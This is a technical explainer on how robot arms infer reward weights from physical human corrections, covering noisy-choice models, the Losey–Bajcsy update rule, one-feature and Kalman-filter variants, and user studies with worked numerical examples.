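# Learning Rewards and Safety Limits from Physical Corrections of Robots

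## What a physical correction tells a robot

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet to a table, high enough that the mug would break if it slipped. A person sitting nearby reaches over and pushes the arm down. A push, pull or guided movement like this, by which a person changes what a robot is doing during a task, is called a physical correction. The example comes from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), by Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, and raises the question of what the robot should do once the person lets go.

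The traditional approach is to treat the push as a disturbance. For safety, the arm gives way while the person pushes, then returns to its planned path. The mug goes back up, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

Alternatively, the robot can bend its path, lowering the part near the push and smoothly adjusting the parts on either side. The mug stays lower around that spot, but nothing else changes, so the arm will carry the next mug as high as it carried this one before the push.

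The robot can instead take the push as evidence that its standard for a good path was wrong. It then gives more weight to staying near the table and replans the rest of the motion. If there is a second table further along, the arm will stay low over that one too. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give this as the main reason to learn a standard and not just a path.

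### Paths, rewards and springs

Making this exact takes a few terms. A trajectory is the sequence of positions, and where relevant speeds and forces, that a robot plans or carries out. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory that may matter to a person, such as its length, the height of the mug above the table, or the peak force when the mug lands. The reward is a score for trajectories, and in most of this work it is a weighted sum of features:

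R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, each Φ is the total of one feature along it, and each θ is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. The planner looks for the trajectory with the highest R. If only a short path earns reward, the arm moves in a straight line from cabinet to table, however high that line is. If closeness to the table also has some weight, the best trajectory dips. Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the force the person applies, because a robot that does well only while somebody holds it in place is not doing the task.

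A limit, or constraint, is a condition the robot must not violate, no matter how much reward it could gain. An example is "Never tilt a full mug past 20 degrees."

A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Some recent systems use corrections to adjust a policy without inferring a reward from them. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), human corrections supply a small set of coordinated joint movements. The robot then learns by trial and error which adjustments to make within that set, using a task reward it already has. The corrections narrow the robot's search but don't define what counts as a good result.

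Underneath the planning there has to be something that moves the motors, and for robots that people touch it is usually impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985. The arm behaves as though a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. In the simplified version that Losey and colleagues ran on their robot, the command to the joints is:

torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

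K is the stiffness of the spring and B is the strength of the damper. The arm pulls back harder the further a person pushes it from its path, and a lower K makes it feel softer. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains the same idea in plain language.

Impedance control is compatible with learning, although experiments use it as the baseline. Its formula doesn't specify where the planned path comes from, so a robot that learns from pushes can use exactly the same spring and damper and move the path the spring is attached to. If the path never moves, the robot is treating the push only as a disturbance. Losey and colleagues keep some resistance on purpose. They replan from the start of the task rather than from wherever the person has dragged the arm, because a person who feels no pull cannot tell where the robot is planning to go or whether it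 needs another push.

Losey and colleagues compared all three readings in simulation, using a point robot moving in a plane and a simulated person who stepped in whenever the robot strayed too far from the desired path. In one task the robot had to carry coffee without passing over a laptop. The learning robot went around the laptop on its own after four corrections. The path-bending robot changed its path only locally after each correction, and the simulated person had to make more corrections and spend more effort. In a separate task, learning lost far less reward than impedance control alone. The simulated tasks were simple, with two features each, but the reason for the result is clear. Changing the weights fixes parts of the path the person has not reached yet, whereas bending fixes only the part under the person's hand.

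### Four kinds of feedback

People can inform a robot in ways other than pushing it. These methods are easiest to compare by what the person does and what the robot receives.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot observes | What the person could have done instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Gives a complete example of the task, often by moving the arm by hand | A whole trajectory | Shown any other trajectory |
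| Physical correction | Pushes, pulls or guides the arm during the task | A force or displacement, and the moment it came | Pushed in any other way |
| Preference comparison | Says which of two or more trajectories is better | The person's pick | Picked another of the trajectories on offer |
| Stop | Halts the robot | The moment of halting | Let the robot carry on |

The last column comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They observed that all these acts are choices, and that a robot can learn from a choice once it has the set of options the person had and a way to translate each option into a trajectory. For a comparison, both are obvious. A stop translates into whatever the robot did up to that moment, followed by standing still. The person evidently preferred that to the rest of the plan, but the stop doesn't show what the robot should have done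 instead.

Translating a push takes more guesswork. The robot measures a force at one joint configuration and has to guess the person's whole intended trajectory. Jeon and colleagues obtain it by smoothly deforming the planned path so that it passes through the corrected point. The option set is also a guess, because nobody gave the person a list of pushes to choose from. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot that gets this set wrong may infer the wrong reward.

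Researchers disagree about how much to infer from a person's choice of push. In the strong version, the push was about the best one available, while in the weak version, the corrected trajectory is only better than the one it replaced. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the weak version, defining a correction as a comparison between two trajectories. So does Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, because a correction may be only an acceptable recovery from a bad position. For example, someone who grabs a robot's arm to stop it from spilling coffee is not demonstrating the ideal way to carry a mug. The weak version seems the safer default, although the robot learns less from each push.

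The timing of a push is also evidence of what the person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, 2026) found that knowing when a person intervened helped a model use the first movement of the correction to infer where the person wanted the arm to go. Timing added little to inferring the exact goal once the correction was complete. Wang later compared what happened before and after each intervention, using 876 corrections from 120 people, and found that data from before the intervention was good for forecasting corrections and data from after it for inferring the goal.

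### The noisy-choice model

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward that would explain observed behavior. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior that scores well.

If people always did the best thing, every act would rule out every reward under which something else was better. People slip, though, and a seven-jointed arm is awkward to push. So the field mostly uses a model in which better options are more likely but never certain:

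P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of that choice)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The robot computes the right-hand side for every option and divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β grows without bound, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches one.

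Suppose a person can choose only a low path or a high path, and the low one is better by one point of reward. With β = 1 the person chooses the low path 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time. A robot can use these probabilities to infer from a person's correction which path is better. Suppose it gives even odds to two hypotheses, that low is better by one point and that high is better by one point, and then the person pushes the arm down. By Bayes' rule, the same push should raise the robot's confidence that low is better to 73% if it assumes the person's β is 1, and to over 99% if it assumes β is 5.

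Treating pushes as disturbances corresponds to setting β = 0. The robot then assigns every push the same probability under every reward, so it learns nothing from being pushed, which is the right response to an accidental bump.

The danger lies at the other end. If the downward push was an accident and β is 5, one bump has left the robot nearly certain of something false. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved that when a person chooses badly, the probability the model gives to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Their advice is to guess low when in doubt. They also found that β should differ between kinds of feedback, since some are harder to give than others, whereas many earlier systems had left it at 1 for everything. (β means nothing apart from the scale of the reward,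 either. Double every weight, halve β, and all the probabilities stay where they were.)

These results may not carry over to a real robot arm. Ghosal and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons and stops, but not pushes, and they worked mostly in simulated grid worlds, plus a study with seven people. Also, β describes random error, but some human error is systematic. Fitting β to the simulated people's behavior reduced the damage from systematic error when they were short-sighted, but didn't help when they were over-optimistic about what would happen next.

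### From demonstrations to pushes

Ghosal and colleagues trace the idea of recovering an objective from optimal behavior to Kalman's 1964 work on control systems. They credit Ng and Russell with bringing it to artificial intelligence in 2000. Early methods assumed that demonstrators were optimal. Around 2007 and 2008, several groups independently developed the noisy-choice model.

Demonstrations are hard to give on an arm with many joints, because the person has to get the whole arm right at every moment, not only the hand. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) therefore uses coactive learning, in which the robot proposes a trajectory and the person only has to improve it slightly. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes a fuller version.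 People could take hold of the robot's wrist, which made the arm feel weightless, and move one point of the path to a better place, or they could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list.

Regret is the true reward a robot loses by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. If each improvement closes, on average, at least a fixed fraction α of the gap to the best trajectory, then average regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/(α√T). Small improvements therefore slow learning but don't prevent it. Five people training a Baxter robot on grocery-checkout tasks needed about five and a half minutes per task.

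Jain and colleagues also gave the same kind of feedback to an algorithm that treated every improved trajectory as ideal. On the grocery tasks, coactive learning averaged 0.89 on a measure of how well it ranked trajectories, where 1 is perfect, while the other algorithm averaged 0.45. Other differences between the two algorithms may explain part of the gap, but the result favors treating a correction as an improvement rather than an ideal.

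In coactive learning, a correction improves the robot's next attempt. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues enabled the robot to learn during the current attempt as well. They treated the true weights as hidden and each push as an observation of them, so the robot could update its weights and replan while still carrying the mug. Ten people corrected a seven-jointed arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Compared with impedance control alone, learning reduced people's effort and the time they spent pushing in every task. On a seven-point scale, ratings of how well the robot understood what people wanted rose from 1.70 to 5.10. Ratings of its predictability did not improve, and one participant remarked that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode".

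The test was easy because the researchers chose the correct behavior and showed it to the participants beforehand, and because the robot had to learn only one weight per task, on a feature it could already measure. The study is therefore good evidence that pushes carry usable information when the robot has this little to learn. It did not include a path-bending robot, so the comparison with one rests only on simulations.

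### What a builder has to settle

Outside the laboratory, a physical correction can usually be interpreted in several ways. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The same drag moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have intended any of these effects.

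The robot may also be unable to represent what the person meant. If the person was worried about steam near their face and no feature measures that, no setting of the weights will express the worry. A simple learner will still adjust the weights of whatever features the push changed. Some wishes do not show up in a push at all. Ngui and colleagues give the example of wanting a cup kept away from a laptop when both are on the table, which a push can't show because the distance between them stays the same wherever the arm goes.

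A correction can also leave it unclear whether the person wants a trade-off or a limit. Someone who pushes the arm down once could mean "lower is better" or "never above 30 centimeters". Only the first would let the arm go above 30 centimeters when that shortens its path enough.

It is also unclear where else the lesson applies. The person pushed down a full mug over this table on one occasion, but tomorrow the mug may be empty or someone else may be sitting there. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task.

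## Turning a push into a change of reward weights

When a person pushes down on an arm that is carrying a mug, the robot measures torques at its joints. It has to use them to change the reward weight on closeness to the table. Losey and colleagues derived a rule that converts the torques into changes in the weights fast enough for the arm to change course while the mug is still in the air.

### Weights the robot cannot see

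In their formulation, the true weights are part of the state of the world, like the arm's position, but the robot has no sensor that measures them. A push is an observation that depends on the weights. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot has to act without knowing the weights, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible set of weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation.

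To revise it, the robot needs the probability of the push under each set of weights. Losey and colleagues calculate this with the noisy-choice model, treating pushes as the options. A push is likely if it gains a lot of reward, counting both its immediate effect and the best behavior that could follow.

An exact solution would give the best possible response to every push, including moves made only to gather information, such as dipping the arm slightly to see whether the person relaxes. But exact solutions take too long to compute. Losey and colleagues cite a toy problem with a four-dimensional state that recent solvers could not solve exactly within a second. A seven-jointed arm has fourteen dimensions of position and velocity, plus one for every unknown weight. The researchers therefore made three simplifications.

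The robot plans as though it will learn the true weights at the next instant. Roboticists call this approximation QMDP, and it separates acting from learning. The robot chooses the best action under its current estimate of the weights, and it updates that estimate whenever the person pushes it. Its plans never include actions taken to gain information or rely on the person to move the arm for it.

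The robot also replaces the belief with a single best estimate of the weights. This saves a lot of computation, but the robot then can't tell a weight that ten pushes have confirmed from one that the designer guessed.

The last simplification is to work with whole trajectories. A planner finds the trajectory with the highest reward under the current weights, and the spring-and-damper controller follows it. To learn from a push, the robot guesses which trajectory the person intended and compares it with its own, rather than calculating the value of the torque at each moment.

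### From a push to an intended trajectory

That guess is the intended trajectory. Losey and colleagues construct it with a technique from Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, who had used it to bend a robot's future path directly:

intended trajectory = planned trajectory + μ × A⁻¹ × push

A trajectory here is a list of joint positions, one for each time step. The push is a list of the same length, with the measured torque at the current step and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a given torque bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. If A were the identity matrix, only the point under the person's hand would move, leaving a spike in the path. Losey and colleagues build A to penalize moving a point away from its neighbors. Multiplying by the inverse of A spreads the push to the points on both sides,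 while the start and end stay fixed.

Suppose the path has five points between a fixed start and end, and a push moves the middle point down by 15 centimeters. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues used, the five points move by 5, 10, 15, 10 and 5 centimeters, in the shape of a tent. In the 2017 study, Bajcsy and colleagues used a version based on acceleration, which rounds off the peak.

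Neither shape comes from the person, and the choice of shape can affect how much the robot learns from equal pushes at different times. In the five-point example, the same torque at the first point would move that point by only about 8 centimeters, and the total movement of the five points would be little more than half as large. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) mentions alternatives, including choosing A by optimization and learning it from human data. Losey and colleagues concede that preferences about the timing of a motion would need an entirely different construction.

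### Deriving the update

The next step is a model of how people choose an intended trajectory. Losey and colleagues assume that it scores well on the person's true reward but stays fairly close to the planned trajectory, since a bigger bend takes more effort:

P(intended trajectory) = exp(R(intended) − λ × distance²) / Z

The distance is between the intended and planned trajectories, and λ is how much the person minds effort. Z normalizes the probabilities so that they add up to one. It is the integral of the same exponential over the enormous space of all trajectories the person could have intended. Z also depends on the weights, so the robot would have to recompute it for every set of weights it considered.

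Losey and colleagues get rid of the integral with Laplace's method. Near the planned trajectory, they replace the exponent with a quadratic approximation, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer. They keep one factor of that answer, exp(R(planned)), and arrive at:

P(intended trajectory) ≈ exp(R(intended) − R(planned) − λ × distance²)

The reward is a weighted sum of features, so R(intended) − R(planned) equals θ · ΔΦ. Here ΔΦ is the list of differences between the two trajectories' features, and the dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results. The effort term doesn't contain the weights, so it plays no part in choosing between them. The robot also starts with a prior, a bell curve of variance α around its initial weights θ₀. Its best estimate is then the θ that maximizes:

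θ · (sum of ΔΦ over all pushes so far) − |θ − θ₀|² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α × (sum of ΔΦ). Taken one push at a time, this is the update rule:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended trajectory − features of planned trajectory)

If the intended trajectory has more of some feature than the planned one, that feature gains weight, and if it has less, the feature loses weight. The robot then replans with the new weights and starts following the new trajectory. (Bobu and colleagues write the rule in terms of costs instead of rewards, which turns the plus sign into a minus.)

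α is a learning rate, unrelated to the α in the regret bound for coactive learning. With a small α, the robot takes small steps and relies more on its initial weights. The noisy-choice model's β, which measures how reliably people choose, is 1 throughout this derivation. Any other value would multiply α, so a designer who sets the learning rate also decides how much to trust the person.

### The mug, with numbers

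Suppose the reward has two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the mug, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At first, only uprightness has a nonzero weight, and α is 0.5. Someone then pushes the arm down.

| | Closeness to table | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned trajectory | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Intended trajectory | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Difference | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Difference × α | +0.20 | −0.05 |
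| Old weight | 0 | 0.50 |
| New weight | 0.20 | 0.45 |

With the old weights, the planned trajectory scored 0.45 and the intended one 0.40, so the planned one wrongly ranked higher. After a single push, the new weights give the planned trajectory 0.465 and the intended one 0.50, which reverses the ranking. The robot then looks for the best trajectory under the new weights, and that trajectory may run higher or lower than the intended one.

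The weight on uprightness also fell. The person may have been willing to accept a little tilt in exchange for a lower mug, or their hand may have twisted the robot's wrist by accident, but the update is the same either way. Constructing the intended trajectory makes an accident worse, because it spreads the twist to neighboring points along with the downward push. Updating only the feature that changed most would have left the weight on uprightness at 0.50.

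The scale of the features also matters. If the designer had measured closeness on a scale from 0 to 100, the same push would have changed its weight by 100 times as much, and each unit of that weight would have had 100 times the effect on the reward. The push would therefore have changed the reward 10,000 times as much. To avoid this, Losey and colleagues normalize their features so that all have the same sensitivity.

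### What the missing integral would have done

Losey and colleagues keep only one factor of the result that Laplace's method gives. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) uses the full result to learn from demonstrations. Its formula has one term for how steeply the reward slopes at the demonstrated trajectory and another for how sharply it curves there, and both depend on the weights. Together, these terms favor rewards under which the demonstration is near the top of a steep peak. The computing time grows with the cube of the trajectory's length, but Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear growth by approximating the robot's dynamics.

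A made-up example with three options shows the normalizer's effect. The person can leave the arm alone, at a closeness of 0.3 with no effort penalty, push it to 0.7 with a penalty of 0.8, or push it to 1.0 with a penalty of 2.45.

| Weight on closeness | Full model: chance of pushing to 0.7 | Full model: chance of leaving the arm alone | Simplified formula: score for pushing to 0.7 (1 at weight 0) |
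|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 65% | 1 |
| 4 | 48% | 22% | 5 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.8% | 55 |
| 20 | 1% | under 0.1% | about 3,000 |

In the full model, a push to 0.7 suggests a weight of around 4, because somebody who cared much more would have pushed further. In the simplified formula, the score always rises with the weight, so only the prior limits the weight, and it has little effect after many pushes. Dropping the integral also means that earlier pushes no longer steady the estimate, so the tenth push moves the weights as far as an identical first one.

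The third column shows that the simplified formula also loses the information in a person's decision not to push. If the person watches the arm go by and does nothing, the full model counts that as evidence that closeness has a low weight. In the simplified formula, no push means that the intended and planned trajectories are identical, so every set of weights gets the same score and the robot learns nothing, even if the person has watched it carry twenty mugs without pushing it.

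The approximation is reasonable for a single small step, but its errors build up over many steps. The exact step would compare the features of the intended trajectory with the average features of the trajectories people would choose under the model. The approximation replaces that average with the features of the planned trajectory, which is the most likely choice under the model at the current weights.

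### When the weights stop moving

The intended trajectory is always the current plan plus a bend, so it differs from the plan whenever the person is applying a torque, however good the plan has become. The weights keep changing as long as the bend changes some feature, and they stop when the person lets go. If the person's hand still rests on the arm after the mug has reached the right height, the robot keeps learning to carry it lower.

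This makes the length of a push matter as well as its strength. Bobu and colleagues wanted their robot to update and replan 60 times a second, but their planner was too slow. After registering a push, the robot ignored further torques until it had finished replanning. The person would then feel the arm change course and let go. A faster planner would fit more updates into the same push, so a learning rate that works on one computer may be too high on a faster one.

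If the person pushes too hard, or α is too large, the weights overshoot and the person has to push back. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, worked out when a push helps. Call the step g, before multiplying by α, and call the gap between the true and current weights e. The push brings the weights closer to the true ones exactly when:

α × |g|² < 2 × (e · g)

The step must point at least roughly toward the true weights and must not be too long. Suppose the true weights in the mug example are (0.4, 0.5). The first push cuts the error from 0.40 to about 0.21, even though it wrongly lowers the weight on uprightness. With any α above about 1.9, the same push would increase the error. Mehta and colleagues describe a person who overcorrects an arm near a pitcher, so that the arm keeps alternating between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

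They add a correction to the rule, training a neural network on simulated, error-prone people so that the condition holds for as many pushes as possible. When twelve participants taught a real arm three tasks, they spent less time correcting it with this method than with two earlier modifications of the rule, and the learned behavior had lower regret. However, the training requires a guess about which preferences are likely, and that guess included two of the three tasks. In simulations where the guess was wrong, the method did about as well as the unmodified rule.

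### Older routes to the same rule

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* applied this update to robot arms before Losey and colleagues did. The update goes back to an earlier algorithm called the preference perceptron. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), the perceptron starts with all weights at zero and proposes an option. A person returns a better one, and the algorithm adds the features of the better option to the weights and subtracts those of its own proposal. The algorithm doesn't need information about how large the improvements are. If some of the feedback isn't an improvement, the regret bound loosens by an amount that depends on how bad that feedback is.

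*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same update in yet another way, as the gradient of a loss function that penalizes the robot for choosing differently from its teacher.

The rule that Losey and colleagues use is also related to maximum margin planning. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) look for costs under which the planner's best plan mimics an expert's demonstration, and they require the demonstration to have a lower cost than the alternatives by a margin. The online version of their method becomes Losey and colleagues' rule if the margin is removed and the intended trajectory replaces a fresh demonstration.

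These connections are useful because the perceptron's guarantee doesn't rely on the noisy-choice model or on Laplace's method, so a builder who doubts that model still has a reason to use the rule. But the guarantee requires feedback that tends to improve on the robot's plan. In coactive learning a person supplies the improved option, whereas here a formula fills in most of it. If the bend lowers the mug where the person wanted but also lowers it onto a laptop further along, the intended trajectory may be worse than the plan.

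Methods still usually start by comparing a corrected trajectory with the planned one. Wang uses recorded corrections, so there is no need to guess how a push would bend the trajectory, and compares each correction only with the part of the plan that the robot had not yet carried out. Wang also replaces the weighted sum with a nonlinear function.

### How much the shortcuts lose

Losey and colleagues tested their approximations in simulation against a fuller solution. A point robot carried coffee across a plane, and the only unknown was whether closeness to the table mattered. The fuller method tracked the probability that it did, starting at 10%. To make the comparison fair, they chose α so that the first update had the same effect in both methods.

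When the simulated person behaved as the noisy-choice model predicts, normalized regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the learning rule, about 13% higher. In another version, the person guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far. The fuller solution again did somewhat better, partly because the person had to correct it at one fewer time step.

The result supports the shortcuts only in part. The fuller solution also used QMDP, so the comparison doesn't measure what the robot loses by never exploring. Its belief also covered only two possible weights, 0 and 1. With one unknown weight, a push can't teach the robot about the wrong feature, and the unbounded growth in the table above can do little harm. Losey and colleagues could not run the fuller solution on a realistic problem, for the same reason they needed an approximation.

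Their comparison with a robot that only bends its path shows the value of the update more clearly. Both robots computed the same bend from each push, so the learning robot's advantage in avoiding the laptop came from changing the weights, not from interpreting the push better.

### Learning against impedance control

In the 2017 study by Bajcsy and colleagues, the learning robot and the robot with impedance control alone used the same controller. The only difference was that the learning robot changed its reward weights. After a practice task, each of the ten participants did all three tasks twice with each robot, and the researchers balanced which robot people used first. Each motion lasted 15 seconds.

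Learning saved people effort and time and brought the arm's motion closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three differences). The survey results, on a seven-point scale where higher is better, were mostly just as clear.

| Survey topic | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Little effort needed to correct it | 1.25 | 5.10 |
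| Robot worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant (p = 0.82), and neither is the difference on a second question, about how surprising the robot's responses were. People also did marginally better on their second attempt with impedance control, but not with learning. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to, which seems plausible. With impedance control, the arm gives way where it is pushed and then springs back, whereas a push on the learning robot can change the rest of the motion by an amount that depends on weights the person can't see.

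The researchers set the true objective themselves because they couldn't observe people's own objectives directly and needed a known one to measure the robot's performance. Participants were therefore reproducing a motion they had already watched, with instructions to interact as little as possible. At home, a person may have no exact height in mind, may stop pushing once the mug is low enough, or may push differently from one day to the next. The study doesn't show how well the rule works in these cases. All ten participants also had technical backgrounds.

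In each task, the reward contained only path length and the property that needed fixing, and Bajcsy and colleagues calculated performance from that property alone. If someone tilted the cup while pushing it toward the table, the robot had no weight on uprightness for the push to reduce, and the tilt did not lower its measured performance.

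## Working out which part of a correction was meant

The downward push in the mug example also lowered the weight on uprightness, although the person may have tilted the mug by accident. If so, the robot may keep carrying the mug at an unwanted slant. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. The person has to notice the slant and push again to reverse it, and that push may disturb the height.

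### Updating one feature at a time

To solve this, they assume that each push is meant to correct a single feature. The robot infers which one and changes only that feature's weight. Since it chooses again at every time step, a person can still correct several features during one task.

To choose, the robot needs to predict what an ideal push about each feature would do. Its planned trajectory is the best one under the current weights, so a small change to one weight gives a slightly different best trajectory, with slightly different features. Call the direction of that change Jᵢ for weight i. The more closely a push's feature differences ΔΦ line up with Jᵢ, in either direction, the more likely it is that the person meant feature i:

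P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

Calculating Jᵢ exactly would mean replanning for a slightly different value of every weight, which takes too long while somebody is pushing. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The rule then becomes very simple: update the weight of whichever feature changed most, and leave the rest alone. (This is another reason to normalize the features, since otherwise the one with the largest units would always win.)

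In the mug example, the push changed closeness by +0.40 and uprightness by −0.10, and α was 0.5.

| | Closeness to table | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the ordinary update | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| After the one-feature update | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the true weights are (0.40, 0.50), the two rules have similar errors after this push, about 0.21 for the ordinary rule and 0.20 for the one-feature rule. The difference grows with more pushes. A second push with the same feature changes would bring the one-feature rule exactly to the true weights, while the ordinary rule would be at (0.40, 0.40) and the person would still have to restore the weight on uprightness.

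The one-feature rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had raised closeness by only 0.15 and lowered uprightness by 0.20, the robot would have wrongly cut the weight on uprightness to 0.40 and left the weight on closeness at zero. The ordinary rule would also have cut the weight on uprightness to 0.40, but it would have raised the weight on closeness to 0.075.

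Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in simulation. The simulated person wanted the robot to carry coffee closer to the table and had no preference about how near it came to their body. When this person pushed perfectly, the robot behaved the same under both rules. When the pushes were noisy and tended to pull the robot toward the person, the person had to correct it during an average of 5.24 time steps under the ordinary rule and 3.56 under the one-feature rule.

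Twelve people then taught a real robot arm two tasks with each rule. In one task, only the weight on table distance was wrong, so the arm carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which rule the robot was using but received no instructions on how to teach it.

| One-feature rule compared with the ordinary rule | Only table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
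|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Final cup angle | Better | Better |
| Final distance from table | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The one-feature rule did significantly worse on table distance (p < 0.001). The failure described above is a likely cause, though the study did not test this. Whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot learned nothing about height, whereas under the ordinary rule it learned a little from every moment of the push. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the rules. The one-feature rule therefore seems useful when several weights may be wrong. If a designer already trusts every weight but one, freezing the others would prevent unintended learning without the robot having to guess which feature the person meant to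 correct.

### How misreading shows

When a robot misreads a push, the person tends to have to push again. In the same study, participants reported having to undo earlier corrections more often with the ordinary rule. In the task with two faults, the weights learned under that rule matched the true weights less closely for a time partway through, as people taught the arm something wrong and then had to reverse it.

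A builder can look for this in a log of the weights. Losey and colleagues measured the total distance the weights traveled. If the weight on uprightness goes from 0.50 to 0.45, 0.52, 0.46 and back to 0.50, it has traveled 0.22 even though it ended where it began. A weight that swings back and forth while the person keeps correcting the same thing suggests that the steps are too large. If the weight drifts while the person is correcting something else, the robot is probably attributing the push to the wrong feature.

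People may also push harder when the robot doesn't respond as they expect. This can make things worse, because a harder push produces a larger step and magnifies any accidental twist.

When Mehta and colleagues tested one-feature updating and another earlier method, some participants gave up after a few corrections, leaving the robot with high regret. Others spent a long time correcting the robot, and its regret was still high. A short correction time is therefore not evidence that a robot has learned the task unless someone also checks what it learned.

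### Keeping track of uncertainty

One-feature updating discards the smaller part of a push, even when it is informative. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, instead adjust each weight according to how uncertain the robot's estimate of it still is. They use a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The update has the same form as before, except that a gain matrix K replaces the learning rate α. The robot also keeps a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related.

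In the simplest case, each weight affects only its own feature, one for one, and the person's preferences stay fixed. The gain for each weight is then:

gain = variance of the weight / (variance of the weight + variance of the person's error)

Suppose the person's error has a variance of 1. The weight on closeness is a guess, also with a variance of 1, but the designer is fairly sure about the weight on uprightness and gives it a variance of 1/9. The gains are then 0.5 for closeness and 0.1 for uprightness. The same push as before moves the weight on closeness from 0 to 0.20 and the weight on uprightness from 0.50 to 0.49. It also halves the variance of the weight on closeness, so an identical difference next time would add 0.13 instead of 0.20. Earlier pushes again make the estimate less sensitive to later ones, which they did not do under the simplified rule.

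The robot can use its uncertainty in two further ways. During teaching, it can choose a starting position or virtual scene where a correction would be most informative. If it is unsure whether the person minds coffee passing over a table, it should start near the table, because a correction made far away reveals nothing about that preference. Once the person has left, the robot can plan cautiously. Losey and O'Malley generate sets of weights one standard deviation above and below the estimate, find the best trajectory for each set, and plan with the set whose best trajectory scores lowest.

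In their simulations, which involved no real people, the filter learned faster than the ordinary rule, even though the simulated people broke its assumptions by moving a single point of the path each time. Choosing the scene helped most when the robot already had one weight nearly right and knew little about the other.

Under the filter's formulas, how much surer the robot becomes after a push depends on the scene and the robot's current estimate, but not on what the person did. This makes it easier to choose scenes in advance, but it is also a weakness, because a confusing push makes the robot just as much surer as a clear one. The method suits a robot that practices with its user before working alone, provided the designer can say which initial weights to trust.

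### Pushes that belong together

The side effects of a push are not always accidental. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag toward a wet part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so pushing the first arm toward the dry side squeezes or stretches the bag. Pushing the second arm the same way restores the bag's shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person doesn't care about the bag.

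Their method scores the whole sequence. After each push, the robot bends its previous trajectory a little further, so a series of pushes gives a series of trajectories. For each candidate reward, the robot adds up the rewards of these trajectories, counting recent ones more, and subtracts a penalty for the person's total effort. The result is called the accumulated evidence, D. The probability of the sequence is then roughly:

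P(sequence | weights) ≈ exp(D) / exp(highest D possible with that many pushes)

The denominator partly replaces the normalizer that the ordinary rule drops. A candidate reward scores well only if the person's pushes were close to the best available under it. For example, if the person cared only about reaching the dry side, they would have had no reason to put effort into restoring the bag's shape.

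Finding the highest possible D is slow because the robot has to search over both the timing and the force of every push. Li and colleagues do this before the task starts, by trying random timings and optimizing the forces for each. During the task, the robot only has to look up the stored values.

Nine people corrected a pair of real arms carrying a bag, and the robots had to identify the right reward among three candidates.

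| How the robot read the pushes | Correct reward identified |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| Each push separately | 31% |
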